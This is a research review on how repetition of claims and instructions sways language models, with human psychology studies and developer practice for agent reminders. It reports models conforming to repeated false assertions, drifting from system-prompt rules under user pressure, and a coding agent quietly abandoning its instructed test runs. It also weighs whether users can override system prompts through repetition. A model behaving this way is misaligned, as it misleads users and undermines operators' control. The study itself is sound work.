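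Liu and colleagues' history test is more informative because it changed only the assistant's earlier replies. They replaced these with either a neutral sentence offering help or replies that GPT-4o had written to a version of the request without the conflicting demands. Compliance with the system prompt improved with the neutral sentence and improved further with the clean replies. The direction was consistent, but the text doesn't give the size of the gain. The user's demands remained in the context, so at least part of their influence had come through the model's earlier compliance with them. The results of Robinette and colleagues' scripted conversations point the same way, but those conversations had no conflict between a system prompt and a user.

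Liu and colleagues also tried to rule out recency by moving the system prompt to the end of the context. They measured a role's influence by how much removing its text changed the probabilities for the reply's first word. In replies that broke the system prompt's rules, the lower roles still had more influence than the system prompt, which they take as evidence that role matters, not position. But it isn't surprising that the system prompt had less influence in replies that broke its rules. The useful figure would be how often the model disobeyed after the move. In WhoWins, moving the operator's line to the end clearly made it win more often in both model families that allowed the move.

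A single earlier reply can strongly affect what a model does next. Okamoto and colleagues added a second turn to some of their purchasing conversations. In one test, DeepSeek V3.2 first recommended a certified supplier, and the employee then reported a manager's order to buy the cheapest option. The model kept to the certified supplier 25% of the time if nobody had pressured it in the first turn, and 95% of the time if it had already resisted a similar appeal to a manager's authority.

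Violations persisted in the same way. Kimi K2.5 sometimes recommended an uncertified supplier at first, and the employee then just asked it to double-check. It corrected itself 62% of the time when it had made the mistake without any pressure, but only 20% of the time when the employee had mentioned a tight budget in the first turn.

Okamoto and colleagues describe this as commitment to an earlier position. A simpler explanation for part of it is that the conversations in which a model resisted pressure are a selected group, and they may have contained something else that favoured compliance, such as the order in which the suppliers were listed. The pressure from the first turn also stays in the context, so in the budget case the model still had the employee's argument in front of it when it reconsidered. These are also individual comparisons from a study with only 25 trials per condition,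 and they use only the trials that went one way in the first turn.

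## Experiments with repeated claims: do models treat copies as evidence?

Researchers have isolated the effect of repetition much better for factual claims than for instructions. They can show a model the same news report once, three times or ten times and then ask whether it is true, without a long conversation or earlier replies affecting the result. These experiments should reveal whether a model gives extra weight to copies that add no information.

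Believing a claim is different from obeying an instruction, though. Several independent sources are a good reason to believe a claim, but an instruction is neither true nor false. A model can follow "never quote prices" without believing anything about prices. But the answers in these experiments don't always reflect what a model would judge to be true either. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models proposed answers to problems and, in separate trials, asked whether those answers were correct. On logic problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. A model that changes its answer after reading a repeated claim may be going along with the text without accepting it as true, which is closer to obeying.

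### One assertion is often enough

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they inserted a block of text and asked the question again. In the main condition, the block was six identical lines reading "The answer is X", with no speaker named. X was the wrong option that the model had rated most likely. The models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check.

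Paraphrasing the six lines made almost no difference (65.9%), but the figure fell to 15.2% when the lines asserted an option that didn't exist. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered it to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. The models also corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers when the six lines gave the right one. They seem to have treated the text as some kind of evidence even when it wasn't attributed to anyone.

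The 66.5% figure doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, although the block repeats its claim six times. Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two of the datasets. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| How the wrong answer was asserted | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line repeated, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
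| Each line from a different named speaker | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

One bare line had the largest effect, and further copies weakened it. The experiment therefore shows that a single assertion can have a strong effect, but gives no evidence that repeating it strengthens that effect. Because one line already changed nine answers in ten, there was little room for copies to increase the effect. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat one line as a concise cue but start to treat many identical lines as interference, and they caution against reading the figures as a clean dose-response curve. A second named speaker added 16 points, but further speakers added almost nothing.

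### From one copy to ten

Testing whether copies make a claim more convincing requires claims that a single statement doesn't settle. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used 80 false claims about invented people in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, so no model could check them against its own knowledge. They showed models each claim in one or more identical news reports, all from different invented outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

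| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% |

Three copies of a report had a very large effect on the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Flash already called nearly every claim true after one report. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from one report to three was not statistically significant, but forcing a choice between true and false may have hidden part of the effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "unsure", it called 11% of the claims true after one report and 59% after three copies.

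Acceptance in the two smaller models fell again as the number of copies rose to ten. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Some of its replies to the longer prompts were cut off before reaching a verdict, but excluding those raises its acceptance rate with ten copies only to 61%. Llama 3.2 accepted only 40% with the unrelated reports added, so a longer prompt may be enough to explain its decline.

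These copies also came from different outlets, so they looked like separate confirmations. A developer who restates a rule is a single source, and Metales and colleagues tested that case too. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 61%, slightly fewer than after a single report. Only phi4's acceptance rate clearly rose with this kind of repetition, from 21% to 62%. The earlier effect in Llama 3.2 therefore came from the apparent number of sources rather than the number of copies.

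Gemini 2.5 Pro also distinguished identical from reworded reports, accepting 76% of claims after three identical copies and 100% after three reports in different words. That is partly reasonable, since identical text suggests copying. But different wording doesn't show that reports are independent, because anyone can have a language model reword a story.

Removing the copies worked better than relying on the model to discount them. In a simulated stream of news, the researchers compared a judge that saw every report with one that saw only one report from each group of near-identical ones. Across four models, removing the copies reduced the share of copied lies that the judge accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims it accepted by at most 4.2 points.

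### Repetition against a more credible source

No other report contradicted those news reports. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables gave different values for one fact, such as a date of birth, and the models had to choose the correct one. When each table named its source, most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. The researchers then tried to overturn that preference by strengthening the social media version in three ways, and measured how much the probability of choosing it rose.

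| Support for the social media version | Average rise |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |

A second copy from the same user was almost as effective as one from a different user, and adding a second user without a second copy had little effect. When the social media version appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's.

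A rise of 30 points is more than a model would show if it just picked one of the tables, whether at random or by position. Such a model would choose the social media version half the time with one table on each side and two-thirds of the time with two against one, a rise of 17 points. Doubling the copies couldn't add more than that even if the model's picks favoured one of the sources. The second copy must therefore have more than doubled the odds of its answer.

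The original preference was sometimes weak, so the reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. Gemma-3-4B favoured the government over social media by only 3.4 points before any repetition. The models also had to choose immediately, without reasoning, and the researchers tested at most two copies.

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave six models two documents supporting one answer to a yes-or-no question and one supporting the other, then repeated the lone document until it appeared four times. This shifted the models' choices towards that document's answer by 9 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model and the dataset. If a model picked a document at random, its chance of choosing that answer would rise by 33 points, from one in three to four in six, so some models gave copies more weight than random picking would and others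 gave them less.

They also divided the same 160 words into four records instead of one, which raised the probability of the answer the text supported by 10 to 33 points. Much of this increase came from the extra headings and labels around each record. When both versions had the same length and formatting, the gain was 1 to 13 points, and in a later test with fictional products the effect was slightly reversed for Mistral-7B. Presenting text as several separate items can evidently give it extra weight, but the effect is small and unreliable when length and formatting are the same.

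#### Can a model learn to ignore copies?

Schuster and colleagues first told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let "simple repetition" influence them. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. They then trained Gemma-3-4B on prompts where one table appeared twice, to match the answer probabilities that the untrained model gave when each table appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in conflicts between government and social media, neither of which appeared as a source type in training. A model's sensitivity to copies therefore depends partly on its training and need not be fixed by how attention works.

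### Paraphrases against independent documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked whether repeating one argument could persuade a model more than giving it several different arguments. He collected web documents on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable. For 200 of these questions, he gave each of four models up to ten documents that opposed its initial answer, either all different or all paraphrases of a single document.

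Paraphrases changed the answer on 70% to 77% of questions and distinct documents on 63% to 68%, with paraphrases ahead by 6 to 12 points in every model. But when an answer did change, it took fewer distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

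Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus, but the two conditions differed in other ways. The questions averaged fewer than five documents on each side, so for many questions the distinct documents probably ran out well before ten, whereas a model could generate as many paraphrases as needed. GPT-4o's paraphrases may also have been clearer than the paragraphs taken from web pages. The models that labelled those paragraphs rated three-quarters of them as only weak evidence. A single document involves no repetition, so any advantage for distinct documents at that point must come from the documents themselves.

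The advantage of paraphrases weakened when the context already contained one document on each side. Models then needed more evidence to change their answers, and in Llama-3.1-70B additional paraphrases lost their effect sooner than additional distinct documents did. Paraphrases still did better in some tests of the smaller models. Asking the models to reason step by step did not correct for the repetition, since it shifted their answers by less than one percentage point on average.

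### Do repeated statements seem truer?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for this effect. The model first rated statements like "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" for one quality, such as how interesting they were. The researchers then reminded it of those ratings and asked it to rate a mixture of old and new statements. Earlier exposure raised truth ratings by 0.54 on a six-point scale, about twice the effect in people, but did not significantly change ratings of interest, sentiment or importance.

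That result has not held up across newer models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) used the same 100 statements as posts in a simulated social media feed. Each model read five short feeds, with one post appearing in all of them, and then rated that post and three it had never seen on a seven-point scale. The table shows the average difference in rating between repeated and unseen posts.

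| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma clearly resembled the 2023 model. It rated repeated posts higher on every scale, with the largest rise for truth. Qwen also rated them higher on every scale, but the largest rise was for importance, which looks like a general effect of familiarity. Llama rated them very slightly truer but lower on the other scales. GPT-5-nano did not rate them as truer, and it rated them less interesting.

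The experiment compares five appearances with none, so we can't tell whether the first appearance alone caused any effect. The models could also comment on or share each post as they read, and their own earlier comments may have influenced their ratings. Even so, the four models had the same opportunity to react to the repeated post and responded quite differently, so repetition doesn't seem to have one general effect on belief.

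### Why the results differ, and what carries over to instructions

A second copy of a claim made it less persuasive in Hu and Qu's test but much more persuasive in Schuster and colleagues' test. Most of the difference probably comes from how much the first copy had already changed the model's answers. Copies added nothing when one statement was enough to change almost every answer, and they added most when a single statement left the model uncertain or competed with a conflicting claim.

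With identical text, the large gains also came from the first few copies, and the effect then levelled off or reversed. Kawada and Kellis similarly found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. These results count against the idea that every copy has an equal chance of being followed, but they don't rule it out, because the tests with five or more identical copies had no competing source in the context.

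These results predict that repeating a rule will help little if the model already follows it reliably, as Lavrenko found when a third copy of his medical instruction added almost nothing. They also suggest that when two rules have equal rank, such as the price rule and the bill rule, a second copy of one could make the model noticeably more likely to favor it. The twentieth copy would probably matter much less than the second.

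The effect on instructions is probably smaller, for two reasons. First, identical restatements from one developer can't look like independent confirmation, as repeated claims sometimes can, and that kind of repetition had little or no effect on most of the models in Metales and colleagues' one-outlet test. Second, Schuster and colleagues put all their sources inside the same prompt. Developers train models to rank system messages above user messages, but probably not to rank a government agency above a social media user. The finding that repetition can override a source's credibility is therefore weak evidence that a customer could override a system prompt by repeating a request.

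Repetition is no evidence that a claim is true, but it can reasonably signal that an instruction is important. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated posts as more important, which suggests that some models may treat repetition as a sign of importance even when nobody intended the emphasis.

Nearly all of these models are small or, by late 2026, well behind the best available. Results for the newer commercial models varied. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not rise with repetition, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat sensitive to copies but responded strongly to information about their source. When a note identified all the reports as reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, compared with 64% after a single report without a note. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people. The model seems to have treated the note as a warning about the content instead of counting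 the copies as one report. A developer who labels a restated rule as an automatic repeat, so that it doesn't cancel a later exception, should therefore check that the label doesn't also weaken the original rule.

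## Experiments on people: belief, persuasion and fatigue

People tend to believe what they hear often, but tune out someone who repeats the same thing too many times. Psychologists have found evidence for both tendencies, mostly with factual statements and persuasive messages and much less with instructions. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have learned some of the same tendencies. They may also respond to repetition in ways that look similar but have different causes.

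### Repeated statements seem truer

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people in three sessions, two weeks apart, whether they believed plausible but obscure statements, and how firmly. The 60 statements included "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" (true) and one that the capybara is the largest marsupial (false). Participants rated statements repeated in every session as more valid over time, whether they were true or false, while ratings for statements that appeared only once didn't change.

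This was the first report of the illusory truth effect, which researchers have since looked for in language models. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies of the effect. Repeated statements were rated 0.53 standard deviations truer than new ones, and the same statement rose by 0.39 from its first rating to its second. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weak results were never published. After correction for this, the estimated effect was 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would then be rated higher than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

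The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement. A familiar statement is easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its cause. Statements that are easy to process for other reasons, such as rhyming or appearing in an easily readable colour, also get higher truth ratings. Ye and colleagues describe a second, compatible explanation, in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, so the statement seems more coherent.

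The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first read a statement. It was only 0.10 when their first task was to judge whether the statement was true, compared with 0.42 when the task was unrelated to truth. When something at the first reading indicated that the statement was false, such as an unreliable source or a correction, repeated statements on average seemed less true than new ones.

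### Most of the gain comes from the first exposure

Most of these studies repeated a statement no more than three times. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) went up to 27. Participants read obscure trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and rated how interesting each item was. A week later, they rated the truth of those items and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

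| Earlier exposures | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure raised the rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 raised it by a total of 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the growth as logarithmic, which would mean that belief keeps rising slowly without limit. But they compared the logarithm only with a straight line. On their logarithmic scale, those 26 exposures should have added almost four times as much as the first. The ratings levelled off much sooner, and beyond nine exposures the differences were not statistically significant.

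### One person's repeated opinion

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, tested whether one person can make an opinion seem widespread by repeating it. They showed 177 students comments from a supposed focus group on preserving open land in New Jersey. Students who read one supportive comment estimated that 57% of the state's homeowners agreed with it. The estimate was 66% after three comments from the same man and 72% after one comment from each of three people. Leaving out the students who misremembered the number of speakers didn't change the pattern.

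Weaver and colleagues report that, on average across their studies, one person speaking three times had 90% of the influence of three people. That figure appears to compare the raw estimates, and by the same measure a single comment already had 79% of the influence of three people in the open-land study. Repetition closed 59% of the gap between one comment and three people in that study, which is a more informative measure. In a smaller study about hiring a chief executive, repetition closed the whole gap on the question of what the students would recommend to the company.

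In the experiment most like a software loop, Weaver and colleagues showed 305 students an emailed comment from a member of an invented Belgian political party. Some students saw three exact copies of the comment, as if the email program had duplicated it. They estimated that 44% of the party agreed with it, compared with 38% among students who saw it once. The difference remained among the 271 students who correctly reported that there was one speaker and that any repeated text was identical. Because the repetition seemed to come from the email program, students had no reason to infer from it that the writer felt strongly or that others had agreed with him.

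Knowing a group's position gave students some protection against the effect of repetition. Reading three versions of one member's argument, rather than a single version, raised the estimate from 43% to 63% for the invented Belgian party but did not change it significantly for the US Republican Party, whose position the students already knew. But in another experiment, on a question where students knew the prevailing view on campus, the effect of repetition returned after they spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article. Weaver and colleagues suggest that people discount a familiar opinion while they remember why it is familiar, and stop once they forget.

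Students also rated the issue as more important to homeowners after reading repeated comments (5.0 versus 4.6 on a seven-point scale). This difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for how widespread the students thought the opinion was. Repetition had apparently made the opinion seem more popular, which made the issue seem more important. This complicates the argument that giving a repeated instruction extra weight is simply a correct reading of emphasis, because repetition can make people think something matters by misleading them about how many others agree.

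These results don't show that the students agreed with the opinion themselves. Weaver and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Harkins and Petty, in which three arguments from one student for a new exam requirement were no more persuasive than a single argument.

### Persuasion can rise and then fall

Cacioppo and Petty (1979), in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, measured agreement directly. In their second experiment, 193 students heard a message calling for more university funding one, three or five times. One version promised no increase in tuition and the other required an extra $70 per quarter. The students then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale and listed the thoughts they had while listening.

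Agreement was highest after three hearings and lower after five, for both versions. The number of arguments the students remembered was almost unrelated to how far they agreed, so the gain didn't come from learning the message better. When they listed their thoughts, counterarguments became less common with repetition and then more common again, while irrelevant thoughts kept increasing. According to *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a summary of the study for students, moderate repetition gave listeners time to appreciate the arguments, and further repetition caused boredom or reactance, the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose.

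Psychologists disagree about the first half of that account. Claypool and colleagues contrast it with experiments by Garcia-Marques and Mackie, who found that people process a repeated persuasive message less analytically. If so, a few repetitions may help because listeners examine the arguments less closely, which is nearly the opposite explanation for the same rise.

The peak also depends on the material. *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments on advertisements, found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures, while recall was still rising at the eighth. *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 curves from experiments on how much people like things they have seen or heard before. Liking also rose and then fell, but Hassan and Barber put the peak at about 62 exposures. Because the peaks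 range from three to 62 exposures, there is no general number at which repetition begins to backfire, even for people.

Reactance seems to depend on whether people think someone is trying to influence them. Hassan and Barber's trivia had no persuasive purpose, and belief never clearly declined with repetition. They describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme included the same claim about its success up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which offset much of the gain.

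Boredom and resistance can also occur separately. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, people saw advertisements against distracted driving for nearly two weeks. They showed more reactance but no more fatigue than people who saw unrelated messages, and the two groups' attitudes did not differ. Anger increased with each exposure.

### Repeated requests

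These experiments all measured opinions, but a developer who repeats a rule wants compliance. The closest everyday parallel is repeated warnings. Clinicians who see the same pop-up alert many times often start dismissing it unread, which is called alert fatigue, and computer users similarly get used to security warnings. This is partly sensible, because people learn that most of those warnings don't matter. A rule such as "never quote prices" is likewise irrelevant to most of the messages it accompanies.

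In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025) tested repeated requests in a laboratory. Participants sat and played a guessing game with a small robot for about ten minutes. The robot then announced a five-minute break and urged them to stand up and walk around, saying either that it would make the robot happy or that it was good for their health. Of the 135 participants, 66 came back a week later, played again and heard a slightly reworded appeal.

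Compliance fell between the first session and the second. The number of participants who stayed seated for the whole break rose from five of the 66 to 18, and average time on their feet dropped from about 200 seconds to 140. Xu and colleagues suggest that the robot was no longer a novelty, or that people felt less need to be polite to it. Participants didn't find the appeals particularly threatening to their freedom, so reactance is a less likely explanation.

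This is weak evidence about repetition itself. Each person heard only two appeals, and everyone in the second session had already heard one. Participants might have been less active simply because they were playing the same game in the same room again. The study also compares a second request with a first one, while a developer has to choose between a second request and none. Perhaps even fewer people would have stood up if the robot had said nothing in the second session, so repeating a request could still be useful even when compliance falls.

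### Do models respond in the same way?

#### The first repetition

The evidence that a first repetition affects models is mixed. Gemma-3-4B gave clearly higher truth ratings to posts it had seen before, but GPT-5-nano did not. In Lavrenko's medical prompts, adding a second copy of the instruction raised compliance by three points.

Something like fluency could affect a model, because it can predict text much more easily when that text has already appeared in the context. But none of the experiments on models tested whether easier prediction makes a claim seem truer or an instruction more binding. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that models may learn human reasoning shortcuts from the text they train on. They tested other biases, such as a preference for the first option in a list, but not repetition. Learning from human text also doesn't easily explain why models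 differ so much, since they all train on large amounts of it.

Repetition can also help models in a way that people don't need. Someone who reads 50 names and then a question about the 25th can go back and count, but a model needs a second copy of the text to do so. This kind of improvement has nothing to do with familiarity or belief.

#### Falling returns

Diminishing returns from repetition are well supported in both people and language models. The third copy of Lavrenko's instruction added almost nothing, much as the tenth exposure to a trivia item adds little for a person. But the similarity is weak evidence of a shared cause, because the attention formula predicts diminishing returns without any psychology, and any measure with a maximum score also produces them as scores near that maximum.

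#### Copies as consensus

Some models confuse copies with independent support, while others do so very little. When Schuster and colleagues repeated a social media user's claim, a second copy from the same user had almost nine-tenths as much effect as a copy from a different user. The students in Weaver's open-land study were better at telling repetition from independent support, though the tasks are too different to rank them directly. By contrast, in Metales and colleagues' test, three reports from one outlet did not persuade Llama 3.2 of any of the false claims.

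The human explanation, that people forget why something is familiar, doesn't easily apply to a language model, because the speaker's name normally stays in its context alongside the text. The nearest equivalent to this forgetting would be software that summarizes a long conversation and leaves out who said what. A customer's repeated demand for a price could then reappear as an unattributed statement that prices are needed.

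For the company's own rules, consensus shouldn't matter at all, because their authority doesn't depend on how many people there support them.

#### Fatigue and reactance

There is no direct evidence of reactance in models, but a few results resemble fatigue. In Hu and Qu's experiment, six identical lines changed fewer answers than one line did, and two small models accepted a report less often when it appeared ten times than when it appeared three times. The added length may explain some of this, and neither test involved instructions. *DIAL* did test instructions, and Gemma-2-9B still followed a restated instruction fairly well when the context held ten copies. Some developers, however, report that models stop following constant reminders.

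If models do respond less to an instruction as it is repeated, the process must be different from human fatigue. A person who dismisses an alert today has been changed by the past month's alerts, whereas a model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed while people use it. Unless the software carries something over, every new conversation starts from the same state, so sending a rule in a million earlier conversations does not weaken it in the next one. Repetition can affect the model's behaviour only through the copies in its current context, or through training that has taught it how to respond to repeated text. That training could include a great deal of writing in which people ignore or resent nagging, so the model may have learned to imitate fatigue.

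Showing a warning less often may help a person take it seriously next month, but including a rule in fewer conversations would not make a model with fixed weights follow it better. The broadband experiment could detect fatigue within one conversation. If the assistant followed the rule less often with copies in all twenty slots than with one copy in the last slot, the extra copies would be weakening the rule's effect.

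## What developers do in deployed systems, and what it implies for system prompts

Developers repeat instructions most systematically in agents, which are products where a model works through a task by calling tools such as a file editor or a web search. One request can lead to dozens of tool calls, and each result puts more text between the system prompt and the model's next step. The software that runs the model, often called the harness, can insert a message at any step. Developers usually call these messages reminders, even when the messages restate a rule in full. Developers have published detailed descriptions of how they send reminders, but hardly any comparisons of the same agent with and without them.

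### Reminders triggered by events

OpenDev is an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal. Its developer reports in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) that the agent consistently began to neglect its system prompt in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. For example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit did so for the first few turns but had quietly stopped after 20 tool calls.

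Bui considered restating the whole system prompt every few turns but thought it would waste tokens on rules the agent didn't need then. Instead, after each round of tool calls, OpenDev checks for eight events, including a failed tool call that the agent hasn't retried, five or more reads in a row, and an attempt to finish while the to-do list still has open items. If OpenDev detects one of these events, it adds a short message about it just before the next model call. For example, an agent that tries to stop early receives a list of the unfinished items.

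OpenDev also limits how often it sends each reminder. It sends the one about unfinished items at most twice and the ones about errors at most three times. If the agent still doesn't respond, the harness accepts its decision and moves on.

Bui gives two reasons for these limits. The first is that a reminder sent at every step becomes "noise the model learns to ignore", which gives the instruction too little weight. The second is that repetition can give it too much weight. Before the limits existed, some reminders fired at every step, and the agent got stuck in a loop, responding to the reminder instead of the task. Bui publishes no figures for either problem, so it's unclear which is more common.

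Specific reminders also worked better than general ones, according to Bui. OpenDev originally answered every error with "try again". Recovery improved substantially when it sorted errors into six types and gave advice for each, such as reading the file again before retrying an edit. This fits the persona study, where corrections of a particular lapse worked much better than restatements.

Bui writes that reminders resolved each of the failures they targeted. But this is an engineer's account of a product that was also changing in other ways, so it is better evidence of what developers find useful than of how much reminders help.

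### Reminders on a schedule

Other products send reminders at fixed intervals. Vectara's *Reminders* describes a feature of the company's platform for building agents. By default, the feature adds a text to every user message, every tool result or both. Developers can set it to skip the first few messages and then add the reminder only every few messages. For crucial rules in long sessions, Vectara suggests skipping the first four to eight messages and then reminding the model every three to five. If a developer skipped six and then sent a reminder every four messages, a 40-message conversation would contain nine reminders instead of 40.

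Vectara publishes no data to support those numbers, but some evidence supports skipping the first messages. In Xiang's experiments, boosting attention to an instruction made the model talk about it unnecessarily, most of all in the first reply. Vectara also restarts the count after the platform replaces a long history with a summary.

Reminders added on a schedule can be irrelevant to what the user is asking. In Vectara's example, a customer asks "how do I deploy?" and the platform adds a reminder that includes a rule about quoting discounts. The broadband company would do the same if it attached "never quote prices" to the question about restarting a router. Vectara notes that such reminders reach the model as if the user had written them.

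Pydantic, which makes Python tools for AI applications, offers both approaches. In its *System Reminders*, a developer can set an interval, a condition, a maximum number of reminders, or any combination of these.

| Product | When it sends a reminder | Where the reminder appears | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDev | After one of eight events, up to a limit | User message | Apparently for the rest of the session |
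| Vectara | Every message, or at a set interval | Inside a user message or tool result | Not saved in the session log |
| Pydantic | At an interval, on a condition, or both | System message | One request, or permanently if the developer chooses |

### One request or the rest of the conversation

By default, the model sees each Pydantic reminder for only one request. Pydantic warns that such a reminder "adds recency; it doesn't keep a rule in force". A reminder sent on every fifth request is therefore absent from the four requests in between. Similarly, in the persona study, messages lost most of their effect once the software had deleted them.

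Pydantic therefore recommends putting rules that always apply in the system prompt, which the model sees on every request. It recommends removing a hint about the next step, or a changing value such as the remaining budget, after one request so that old copies don't accumulate. Developers can make a reminder permanent if it has to influence something several steps later, such as running the tests before finishing. Pydantic has a setting for these reminders that skips adding a new copy while an identical one is still in the context.

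Anthropic also recommends showing the model only the newest copy of a repeated instruction. Its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes some coding loops in which the model makes one tool call at a time when it could make several at once. The guide suggests attaching the same one-sentence instruction after every round of tool results. Anthropic's software then hides the earlier copies, so the model never sees more than one, and any benefit comes from recency rather than accumulated repetition.

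### User message or system message?

Bui sends reminders in OpenDev as user messages because, in early experiments, these produced "noticeably higher compliance rates" than system messages. He gives no figures and doesn't name the models. He argues that after 40 turns another system message blends into the background, while a user message seems to require a response. OpenDev doesn't follow this consistently, since Bui also describes its advice on failed tool calls as a system message.

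Anthropic recommends the system role for rules that must hold even when the user wants something else. Its *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that Claude treats user messages as coming from the end user and gives system messages precedence in a conflict. Pydantic's *System Reminders* now describes sending reminders as system messages too, whereas an earlier version described them as user text inside a label marking them as system reminders.

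These recommendations are compatible, because OpenDev's reminders rarely conflict with what the user wants. A user who asked for a bug fix wants the agent to finish it, so it matters more that the model notices the reminder than that the reminder has authority. Authority matters more for an instruction like "Never quote prices", which has to hold when a customer asks for a price. In the WhoWins tests, gpt-oss followed a late operator instruction over a conflicting one far more often when the instruction was in its proper role than when it appeared as labelled user text.

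Some Claude models (Anthropic names Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5) can ignore a system message that comes right after a tool result, because Anthropic trained them to distrust instructions in that position. Anthropic also specifies that later system messages take precedence over earlier ones, as in OpenAI's Model Spec, so automatically restating the price rule in a system message can also cancel a customer's exception.

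### What the copies cost

Suppose a reminder is 60 tokens long and the software sends it at every turn for 100 turns. If every copy stays in the history, the reminders take up 6,000 tokens by the end. But the model reads the whole history again at every turn, so it reads one copy at the first turn, two at the second and 100 at the last. The total is

$$60 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 60 \times 5{,}050 = 303{,}000$$

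tokens. If each copy disappears after one turn, the total is only 6,000. In the broadband chat, with 300 tokens per exchange, keeping every copy would add about a fifth to the text the model has to process.

Prompt caching removes most of this difference in cost. If a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier work and charge less for that part. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens for cached text. That is 2.5% of the normal input price, which works out to $10. The table uses these prices and ignores any extra charge for storing text in the cache.

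| What the software does | Reminder tokens in the context at turn 100 | Reminder tokens read in total | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds every turn and keeps all copies | 6,000 | 303,000 | $3.03 | $0.13 |
| Reminds every tenth turn and keeps all copies | 600 | 27,600 | $0.28 | $0.01 |
| Reminds every turn and keeps only the newest | 60 | 6,000 | $0.06 | $0.06 |

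The main reason to avoid extra copies of an instruction is that old ones may keep influencing the model after the rule has changed. Price is a weaker reason when caching is used, at least within a single conversation.

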